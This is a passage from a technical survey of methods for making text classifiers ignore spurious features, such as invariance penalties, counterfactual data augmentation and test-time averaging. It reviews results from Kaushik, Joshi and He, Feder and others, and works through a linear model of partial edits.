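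For almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions invariant to Z are those whose inputs Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, only a constant function is invariant. "Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. Real texts may well be among the exceptions, since changing a film's genre leaves many sentences of a review unchanged. But if Z affects the whole text, as a doctor's writing style might, approximate invariance is probably the best a classifier can achieve.

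### When an invariant classifier is the right choice

Veitch and colleagues prove their main result for new data that have the same causal structure and the same overall share of each label as the training data. Only the distribution of the common cause, or the rule for selecting texts, may change. Among invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest training loss is then also the best on the new data if any one of these conditions holds:

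- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, the association comes only from a common cause and is purely spurious, and the common cause adds to the effect of the text without altering it.

The invented votes meet the last condition, because detail raises the chance of a helpful vote by 50 percentage points for both books and clothes. If only book buyers cared about detail, how well it predicted a helpful vote would depend on the share of books, which could differ on another site.

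This theorem compares invariant classifiers only with each other, so a classifier that uses Z might still outperform them all. Suppose reviewers write "I slept with the lights on" only in positive reviews of horror films. Changing the genre would remove the sentence, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it, even though it indicates a positive review in every dataset. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss of all classifiers if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label.

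The result also assumes that overall label shares do not change. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* when they prove that an invariant classifier's expected loss stays constant as the association between a text's source and its label changes. Neither result covers a hospital where the diagnosis is more common than in the training data.

### Tests of the penalty

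Veitch and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on Amazon clothing reviews into which they had planted a spurious feature. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words such as "the", so that the suffix matched the rating (high or low) in 30% of the training reviews. Swapping the suffixes produced exact counterfactuals. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With it, the swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the swap changed 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties made the classifier much less accurate.

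They then used sentiment as the irrelevant property in two tasks, and tested the classifiers by swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the task was to predict helpfulness votes, which the text causes, the marginal penalty reduced the change in predictions. When the task was to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing, which causes the text, the conditional penalty reduced the change. The marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swap on that second task, as it did in the film example.

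The classifiers were trained on reviews in which sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time, then tested on new data with higher rates of agreement. At 80% agreement, the ordinary helpfulness classifier did worse than guessing. Classifiers with the matching penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set. On MNLI, where negation words accompany contradictions, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with a small loss overall. Too strong a penalty made the classifier give every text the same label.

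In the Amazon tests, the researchers created the shifts themselves, by resampling reviews or changing how many votes counted as helpful, and kept the labels balanced. The new data therefore differed from the training data in exactly the way the theorem allows.

Tan and colleagues found much smaller gains when they combined texts from different sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data the imbalance was reversed. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of source and label:

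| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Repeating texts from rare combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding texts from common combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Discarding texts beat all the more elaborate methods on average, including several others that aim for invariance. One possible reason is that two sources differ in far more ways than two suffixes do. Tan and colleagues suggest that features indicating the source may not be separable from those indicating the label.

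However, balancing the data by discarding texts can remove much of it. In the film example, it would remove 120 of the 200 reviews to leave 20 of each kind. If the irrelevant property has hundreds of values, many of them rare, almost nothing might remain.

### Generating the missing versions

Confounder counterfactuals balance the data without discarding any of it, and they remove the need to choose a signature. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) proves that, if Z is purely spurious and the edits are perfect, training on every possible label-preserving edit recovers the best invariant classifier, regardless of the causal direction.

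Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, tried to approximate such edits for clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors, so a doctor's writing style can predict the diagnosis. With N notes and K doctors, the ideal training set would contain every doctor's version of every note, and the training loss would be

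(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(f(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of note i as doctor c would have written it.

An editor who sees only the notes can confuse a doctor's writing style with the characteristics of that doctor's patients. If one doctor mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records it, a naive rewrite in that doctor's style may include a made-up blood pressure reading. For each patient, Feder and colleagues therefore looked for another with similar medications and laboratory results who had the same doctor early in the stay but a different doctor at discharge. They measured how the second patient's discharge summary differed from that patient's earlier note, then added the difference to the first patient's earlier note to estimate the summary the other doctor would have written. In the main experiments, they did this with lists of numbers representing the notes, so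 nobody could check the counterfactuals by reading them.

In one study, classifiers were trained on notes from one Boston hospital and tested on notes from elsewhere. Counterfactual augmentation improved the detection of clinical conditions, raising precision (the share of detections that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of true cases found) by more than 8. For detecting private information left in notes, it raised F1 on the new data from 66.9 to 71.9, with almost no change on familiar data. Reweighting the original notes, without any counterfactuals, raised F1 to 70.0, more than half of that gain. The new hospitals also differed from the first in much more than their doctors' writing styles, so the improvement doesn't prove that the classifier had become invariant to style.

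The shift in the restaurant experiment was more controlled. Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated at 0.72 with the overall rating, then had GPT-4 rewrite them. In the simplest method, they asked GPT-4 to imitate another review chosen at random. In a second method, they chose a review with matching ratings, and in the full method the two reviews also had to differ in whether they mentioned food.

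| Training data | Rewrites added | Accuracy, original dataset | Accuracy, spurious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Originals, reweighted | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Random rewrites | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Matched rewrites | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Matched rewrites that differ on food | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The best method also added by far the most text, which may explain some of its lead over the matched rewrites. But quantity can't explain the whole improvement, because adding 1,000 random rewrites made the classifier worse.

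Counterfactuals have an advantage over reweighting when the correlation is strong. Reweighting gives example i the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), where c is now the value of the irrelevant property. In the film example, each positive horror review gets a weight of 2.5 and each negative one 0.625. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 200 weighted reviews are worth about 128 equally weighted ones. With an imbalance of 95 to 5 instead of 80 to 20, they would be worth only about 38.

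The drawback of augmentation is that errors in the edits do not average out as the data grow. In a simulation with 600 training examples and a strong correlation, Feder and colleagues found that augmentation beat the alternatives even when the edits moved the irrelevant features only about a fifth of the way to their new values. With enough extra data, reweighting did better than augmentation.

### Editors who guess the context

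Even fluent edits with the right labels can leave a classifier sensitive to the confounder. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider a classifier that should predict a review's helpfulness regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone when they dislike a product and in a neutral tone when they like it.

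If half of all reviewers like the product, a review with a positive tone has a 90% chance of coming from a sincere fan. An editor who assumes the reviewer is sincere will write only a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the right counterfactual is a neutral version. Training on the editor's copies teaches the classifier to treat positive and negative tones alike, but not necessarily neutral ones.

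Mouli and colleagues prove that editors who always assume the most likely context never impose more invariance than intended, and sometimes impose less. Their example shows a shortfall only if the training data contains no neutral reviews. In it, only sarcastic fans write in a neutral tone, so an editor who started from a neutral review would guess the context correctly and write a positive version, which would supply the missing invariance. Mouli and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown how often the problem matters in practice. They propose giving editors several plausible contexts for each text.

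Checking that edits preserve the label would not reveal this problem. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of the edits their language models made to remove suspected cues and found that 94 kept the right label, but an editor could score as well and still leave out a whole class of counterfactuals.

### Averaging over edits at test time

A recent method uses confounder counterfactuals without any further training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each new text to give it every value of the irrelevant property, and average the classifier's predictions. Their theory covers labels that cause the text, and assumes that the classifier has learned the true probabilities in its training data. Its logit for a version with value z is then the best invariant classifier's logit plus

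log [P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0)]

In the film example, with positive reviews as Y = 1, this term is −1.39 for horror and +1.39 for romance. A review that the best invariant classifier would rate 90% likely to be positive gets 69% as a horror review and 97% as a romance review. The equal average of the two is 83%, which is the wrong probability, but averaging this way still ranks reviews in the same order as the best invariant classifier. Weights that depend on the text can correct the probability, and Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each version.

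One study tested six language models on two tasks. The first was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the irrelevant property. The second was to judge solutions to mathematics problems, with the user's stated opinion of the solution as the irrelevant property. The study fine-tuned the models on data in which the property was strongly associated with the label, then reversed the association. When fine-tuning covered both the texts and the labels, AUC (0.5 for guessing) rose from 0.271 to 0.930 for occupations and from 0.062 to 0.725 for mathematics. Models fine-tuned on balanced data scored 0.938 and 0.688.

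The gains were smaller for models that had not been fine-tuned and so had not learned the planted association. On the same reversed test data, AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.792 for occupations. For mathematics, it still rose from 0.113 to 0.609, because these models already tended to agree with the user's opinion.

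## Training on texts edited to change the label

Label counterfactuals, unlike confounder counterfactuals, require no list of spurious features. Kaushik and colleagues commissioned them for film reviews and natural language inference, and the results in their 2020 paper shaped what researchers expected from them. The strongest classifier in the paper was BERT, which later language models have far surpassed.

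### The minimal edit

The editors were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each saw a film review with its label and a new label, and received three instructions:

- Make the new label accurately describe the review.
- Keep the review coherent.
- Change nothing unnecessarily.

The third instruction does the most to stop the classifier from relying on spurious features. An editor who ignored it could turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive review of a romance, and genre would still correlate with sentiment.

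Linguists have long used minimal changes too. A minimal pair is two words, such as "pat" and "bat", that differ in one sound and in meaning, which shows that the sound matters in that language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* places its small edits in this tradition. An earlier method for classifiers had annotators highlight the words that supported a label, then deleted those words to create a contrasting text. Highlighting is easier than rewriting, but Kaushik and colleagues thought it was less clear how to train neural networks on the result.

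Some edits were plain substitutions. To make a negative review positive, editors most often inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best". Others were subtler. One editor changed a claim that a film's world "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Some edits changed the reviewer's rating, in one case from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

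A review usually has more than one possible minimal edit. Kaushik and colleagues compared where two editors changed each review. Of the places that at least one editor changed, both changed only about a quarter on average. The overlap fell from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest. One editor must therefore often have left in opinions that another would have changed. Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on such edits can keep a classifier from learning the robust features that the editors did not change.

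In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that small edits produce simplistic changes. They let a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings its rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

### Collecting and checking the edits

Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest 20% of the IMDb reviews to keep the editing manageable, and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Over four weeks they read every revised review and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision left. They picked one revision at random for each of the others, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

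They also sampled 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. Editors rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels while keeping the premise, and rewrote the premise to fit each while keeping the hypothesis, so a pair could have four revisions. For example, "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails "A woman uses a tool". One editor changed "cutting something with scissors" to "reading something about scissors" and labelled the new pair a contradiction.

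That example also shows how much judgement the labels involve, since a woman reading about scissors might still be using a tool. Three other workers therefore checked each revised pair. Kaushik and colleagues accepted unanimous verdicts and decided the remaining cases themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data and kept 6,664 revised pairs for training, four for each of 1,666 originals.

Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. The project cost $10,778, or about $0.94 for each revision in the final datasets.

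### Ordinary training on more data

The training objective is the ordinary loss, averaged over the originals and the edits. For the film reviews it is

(1/2n) Σ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ) ]

where x̃ᵢ is the edited version of review xᵢ and ỹᵢ is its new label. The sum runs over pairs, but no term compares the two predictions within a pair. If someone shuffled all 3,414 reviews and lost the record of which belonged together, the objective would be exactly the same. The pairing matters only because it determines which texts are in the training set.

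Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier this way. The simplest were naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM), which both give each word a weight and ignore word order. A Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the words in order. ELMo and BERT had already learned from large amounts of other text. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for three of the five on the 488 original test reviews and their 488 revisions:

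| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
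| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The SVM trained on originals scored 51% on the revisions, no better than guessing. Kaushik and colleagues connect such failures with spurious features, which stay in place when the label changes. That is probably part of the explanation, but the edits did affect the SVM's predictions, since it would have scored 20% if it had given every revision the label it gave the original. The SVM also cannot capture the meaning of many edits. For example, "supposed to be fantastic" still contains "fantastic", so some errors may come from opinion words that the editor left in place rather than from spurious features like the word "horror".

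Another experiment suggests that the unedited text only weakly predicted sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, so that the remaining text was compatible with either label. An SVM trained on this text scored 57.8% on ordinary test reviews, and BERT scored 49.2%.

Training on the revisions alone is no better than training on the originals alone. An SVM trained only on revisions scored 58.3% on originals. If horror reviews are mostly negative in the originals, they are mostly positive in the revisions, so a classifier trained only on the revisions wrongly learns to treat horror as a sign of a positive review.

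Trained on both sets, the SVM scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. Genre words such as "horror" lost their weight, as did common words such as "will" and "my". Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to people never editing such words, because they are irrelevant to the label. That can't be true of every word they list, since the list includes "even", which is among the words that editors most often removed and most often inserted.

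Adding revisions helps less when originals greatly outnumber them. Adding the 1,700 revisions to 19,000 originals raised the SVM's accuracy on revisions to only 76.2%. If 80% of the horror reviews in the originals were negative, about 75% would still be negative after the revisions were added. BERT, trained on the same mixture, scored 93.9% on revisions with no loss of accuracy on originals.

### Hypotheses that give away the answer

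In SNLI, a classifier can often predict the label without the premise. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% after training on all 500,000 pairs, while always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%. The Bi-LSTM scored 44.0% after training on the originals and revisions together. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the edits, because the second training set was 60 times smaller. The classifier scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, the same number as in the combined set. The edits therefore account for about 16 points of the 25-point drop.

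The fall follows from how the data were built. Editors who revised a premise left the hypothesis unchanged, so each original hypothesis appears three times in the combined set, once with each label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't learn to predict the label from those three pairs. Each group of five also contains two pairs with edited hypotheses, whose wording can still indicate the label. When editors turned a hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often, and negation was already a well-known sign of contradiction in inference data.

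BERT read both sentences and showed a mixed pattern:

| Training pairs | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300, originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With training sets of equal size, the edits raised accuracy by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 points on revised hypotheses, but lowered it by more than 4 points on ordinary pairs. Training on the full SNLI set gave better results than training on the edits for everything except revised premises. Revised premises are the hardest cases for a classifier that relies on the hypothesis, because the correct label changes while the hypothesis stays the same.

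### How much the test revisions resemble the training revisions

The largest gains in these experiments are on revised texts, but the same pool of workers wrote both the training and test revisions, following the same instructions. A classifier could improve on the test revisions by learning how these workers write. Their wording does seem more predictable than the original reviewers' wording. An SVM trained on revisions scored 91.2% on new revisions, while an SVM trained on the same number of originals scored 80.0% on new originals.

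Kaushik and colleagues considered the related danger that a classifier might recognise the revisions and treat them differently. In the invented film data, horror is associated with negative reviews among the originals and positive ones among the revisions, so genre helps a classifier predict sentiment only if it can tell the two sets apart. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original film reviews from revised ones, and it was correct 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the invented data, a classifier that recognised revisions this often could predict sentiment from genre with about 66% accuracy, without using any opinions in the text.

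BERT may have distinguished revised reviews from originals without recognising the editors' style. In the invented data, 80% of positive horror reviews are revisions, so a mismatch between genre and opinion suggests a revision. An SVM weighs each word separately and cannot detect such a mismatch, yet it reached 67.4%. Some individual words must therefore have been more common in one set than in the other. Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether their sentiment classifiers used this difference. The risk is smaller for the inference pairs, where BERT scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, while always answering "revised" would have scored 66.7%.

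For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, researchers in language processing wrote new edits of the same 488 test reviews. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary reviews fell from 93.8% accuracy on the originals to 84.2% on these expert edits. In the experiments of Kaushik and colleagues, BERT trained on 19,000 originals fell only from 93.2% to 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits. People scored about 94% on both the originals and the expert edits, so the expert edits were not simply unclear. Accuracy on the crowd workers' edits may therefore overstate how well a classifier handles small edits in general. The researchers who wrote the expert edits recommend keeping such edits out of the training data because a classifier could learn new shortcuts from them.

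### Reviews from other sources

Texts from other sources avoid this problem, because no editor has touched them. Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. They compared training on 1,700 originals and their revisions with training on 3,400 originals, so that both training sets were the same size. In each cell, the first number is accuracy with originals only and the second is accuracy with originals and revisions:

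| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Out-of-distribution accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, even though the augmented set had only half as many independent reviews. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, where accuracy fell by less than a point. Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM, which were not pretrained on other text, gained most, and ELMo had most of the smallest gains.

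Adding the revisions to the training data slightly lowered two classifiers' accuracy on ordinary film reviews. BERT fell from 90.2% to 88.5% and the SVM from 85.1% to 83.7%, a difference of seven or eight reviews in a test set of 488. The other three classifiers improved slightly.

Some of the same researchers later found that several of the gains were smaller. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the test sets from other sources had not contained equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier that happened to favour the more common label would score higher without being any better at telling the two apart. When they repeated the comparison with balanced test sets, BERT improved from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon, from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp. The gain for naive Bayes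 on Amazon shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3, but all four classifiers in the new comparison still improved on all three sources.

They also tried replacing the human editors with programs that reverse the sentiment of a review. With the best of these programs, BERT scored 78.4% on Amazon, which was lower than its score with the same number of ordinary reviews. So adding texts with reversed labels was not enough, and the quality of the edits also mattered.

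It is harder to say why the human edits helped. The lower weight on "horror" can explain little of the gain on Yelp, where few reviews mention horror films. Removing the influence of words such as "will" and "my" may have mattered more, because they are common in all kinds of text. The edits may also have made it easier to learn which words express opinions, since each edited review differs from its original only in the opinion. This would especially help a classifier with only a few thousand training texts. Either effect would raise accuracy on new data, so the gain alone doesn't show which one occurred.

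The result did not carry over to every task. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that training on the revised inference pairs gave no advantage on MNLI over training on the same amount of ordinary data.

### The dataset in current research

Researchers still use the human revisions to judge machine-written edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) found that adding the human revisions to the original film reviews raised a classifier's accuracy from 77.9% to 92.7% on originals and from 50.1% to 91.3% on revisions. These gains look much larger than BERT's in 2020, but part of the improvement may come from having more data, since adding the revisions doubled the training set.

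Newer models may also have less to gain. *Macro* (2026) tested the language model Gemma 3 12B on two topic-classification datasets and found that ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the available improvement. Adding machine-written edits from one method improved accuracy on both datasets, while edits from another lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used human-written counterfactuals as out-of-distribution test data. On English inference pairs, classifiers trained with additional machine-written edits did worse than those trained without them.

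## How label edits remove spurious features and can hide robust ones

Label counterfactuals raised accuracy on new sources for sentiment but not for natural language inference. Joshi and He offer an explanation based on a classifier simple enough that its weights can be calculated exactly. In their model, edits remove the influence of every feature the editors leave unchanged, including robust features the classifier needs.

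### A classifier with two kinds of feature

The model is adapted from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Each text has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of numerical features:

x_r = y·μ_r + noise

x_s = y·μ_s + noise

In a film review, the robust features x_r might measure the opinion words, and the spurious features x_s might measure the genre. Their average values are μ_r and μ_s in texts labelled +1, and −μ_r and −μ_s in texts labelled −1. In new data, μ_r stays the same, but μ_s may change.

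The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and predicts the label from the sign of the score. Least-squares training chooses the weights that minimise the average of (y − w·x)². These weights satisfy

E[x xᵀ] w = E[x y]

The right-hand side records how each feature varies with the label, and the matrix on the left records how the features vary with each other. If the noise has variance 1 and μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, the solution is

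w = [μ_r/3, μ_s/3]

The classifier relies on robust and spurious features equally, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them. A classifier that had to ignore the spurious features would have weights [μ_r/2, 0], which Joshi and He treat as the ideal.

Because both groups of features are noisy, the classifier does better on the training data by combining them. It is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the ideal classifier. But its accuracy falls to 76% if the spurious features carry no information in new data, and to 50% if their association with the label reverses, while the ideal classifier stays at 84% in both cases. In a similar linear model, Kaushik and colleagues trace reliance on spurious features to noise in the measurement of the robust ones.

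### Editing every robust feature

An edit in this model moves a text's robust features by −2μ_r if its label was +1, or by +2μ_r if its label was −1, and flips the label. The edited text then has the robust features of a typical text with its new label. Its spurious features do not move, so they still match the old label. For texts labelled +1, the averages are:

| Texts labelled +1 | Robust features | Spurious features |
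|---|---|---|
| Originals | μ_r | μ_s |
| Edited copies of texts labelled −1 | μ_r | −μ_s |
| Both together | μ_r | 0 |

The spurious features are now uncorrelated with the label. They are also uncorrelated with the robust features, because the two groups point the same way in the originals and opposite ways in the copies. Least squares therefore gives the spurious features zero weight, and the weights become the ideal [μ_r/2, 0]. As with "horror" in the film reviews, nobody had to identify the spurious features in advance.

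The size of the edit also matters. If editors overshoot, so that the copies express their new opinion twice as strongly as genuine reviews do, the spurious features are still uncorrelated with the label, but they are correlated with the robust features and keep a third of their original weight. Some overshooting is plausible, since the crowd workers' revised film reviews were easier to classify than the originals.

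### Editing only some of them

Joshi and He illustrate incomplete edits with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with each label, and the classifier learns to ignore it. The classifier may then wrongly predict that the premise entails the hypothesis about three children.

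In the model, the robust features split into an edited part, with average μ_r1, and an unedited part, with average μ_r2. The unedited part now behaves just like the spurious features. It matches the label in the originals and contradicts it in the copies, so its weight also falls to zero. The weights become

w = [μ_r1/(1 + a), 0, 0]

where a is the edited share of the robust features, defined as the squared length of μ_r1. For example, suppose there is one feature of each kind and a is 0.25:

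| Feature | Average in texts labelled +1 | Ideal weight | Weight without edits | Weight with partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, edited | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Robust, unedited | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Spurious | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The partial edits have removed the spurious feature, but also the more informative of the two robust ones.

In this model, a classifier could learn nothing useful from an unedited feature under any training loss, not just least squares, because in the combined data the feature is equally likely to point towards either label, whatever the right label is. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for cross-entropy. Giving weight to an unedited feature shifts the logits of the original and its copy by the same amount, which helps one prediction and hurts the other. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented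 Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives the same neglect of unedited features for Fisher's linear discriminant and calls it myopia. Both papers propose changes to the training objective to counteract it.

### How much editing is enough

Joshi and He compare the classifiers on new data in which the spurious features carry no information. They measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the ideal classifier's score. Without edits, the weights differ from the ideal by μ_r/6 on the robust features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones. The robust features contribute 1/18 to the error and the spurious ones 1/9, for a total of 1/6.

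With partial edits, the error is the mean square of the ideal score, plus the mean square of the classifier's own score, minus twice the average product of the two:

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a)/(2(1 + a))

This equals 1/6 when a is 0.5. By this measure, editing fewer than half of the robust features is worse than not editing, and editing more than half is better.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. The difference comes from a mistake in their Appendix A, where the last term is *a* instead of 2*a*/(1 + *a*). When the appendix calculates the error of partial edits, it treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the new data. These features are independent among texts with the same label, but they are correlated across all texts because both depend on the label. The appendix does include this correlation when it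 derives the ideal classifier.

| Edited share a | Error | Error by Appendix A's formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Accuracy breaks even at the same point as the corrected error, and so does the cosine similarity between a classifier's weights and the ideal ones, which is the measure Fan and colleagues use. For unit noise and unit-length averages, their formulas give a similarity of √a with partial edits and 1/√2 without edits, which are equal when a is 0.5. The correction preserves the proposition's main point, that partial edits can be worse than none, but makes the method look considerably safer.

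Even the corrected threshold depends on how strong the spurious features are in the training data. If the squared length of μ_s is s instead of 1, the break-even share is 1/(1 + s), so with s = 3, editing a quarter of the robust features is enough. The threshold also depends on the new data. If the spurious association reverses there, a classifier trained with a = 0.25 is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the classifier trained without edits. If the association persists unchanged, the classifier trained without edits is the most accurate.

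Fan and colleagues use the model to explain why label edits work better for sentiment than for inference. Sentiment depends on relatively few robust features, so one edit can change most of them, while an inference can fail in many ways. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured *a* for either task.

### A test by type of edit

The robust features of real texts are not known in advance, so Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit. The edits replace words or longer phrases, insert or delete words, or change a negation or a quantity. If the model is right, a classifier trained on one type should do well on that type and badly on the others.

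They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
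| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered it on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8%. Training on one type of edit lowered accuracy on another type in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Training on phrase replacements lowered accuracy on other types the least. Joshi and He suggest this is because the category is broad enough to cover other types, such as replacing a single word.

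The damage was less consistent when they repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data. Classifiers trained on word or phrase replacements then did better than the baseline on every type of edit. Only insertions still did harm, lowering accuracy on four of the five other types, most of all on negation, where it fell from 66.8% to 57.8%. The negation test set has only 80 examples, but the pattern for insertions appeared in both experiments. Insertions may do harm because they leave all the original words in place, so a classifier can learn to rely on the presence of extra words and largely ignore whether the others match the premise.

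The harm also depends on the proportion of training texts that are edits. In the linear model, if a fraction q of the training set is edited, an unedited feature keeps 1 − 2q of its association with the label. With equal numbers of originals and edits, none of the association is left. If only a tenth of the texts are edits, 80% is left, for robust and spurious features alike. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 texts, a tenth of them insertions, accuracy on word replacements was 80.4%, about the same as the 79.9% without edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, about 7% of their training examples were edits, and training on one type of edit raised accuracy on other types in 10 of 12 comparisons. A small proportion of edits is therefore safer, but in the linear model it also leaves most of the spurious association in place.

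Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, report a result that seems to contradict the model. They trained systems to find answers in a passage, using all 90,000 original questions and 52,000 edited ones. Some edits changed the subject of a question, such as a football club, and others changed what it asked, such as who the captain was. They measured consistency, the share of edited questions that a system answered correctly, given that it had answered the originals correctly. Adding only edits that changed what was asked raised consistency on changes of subject from 64.7% to 73.3%. Adding only edits that changed the subject raised consistency on changes to what was asked from 52.9% to 59.6%.

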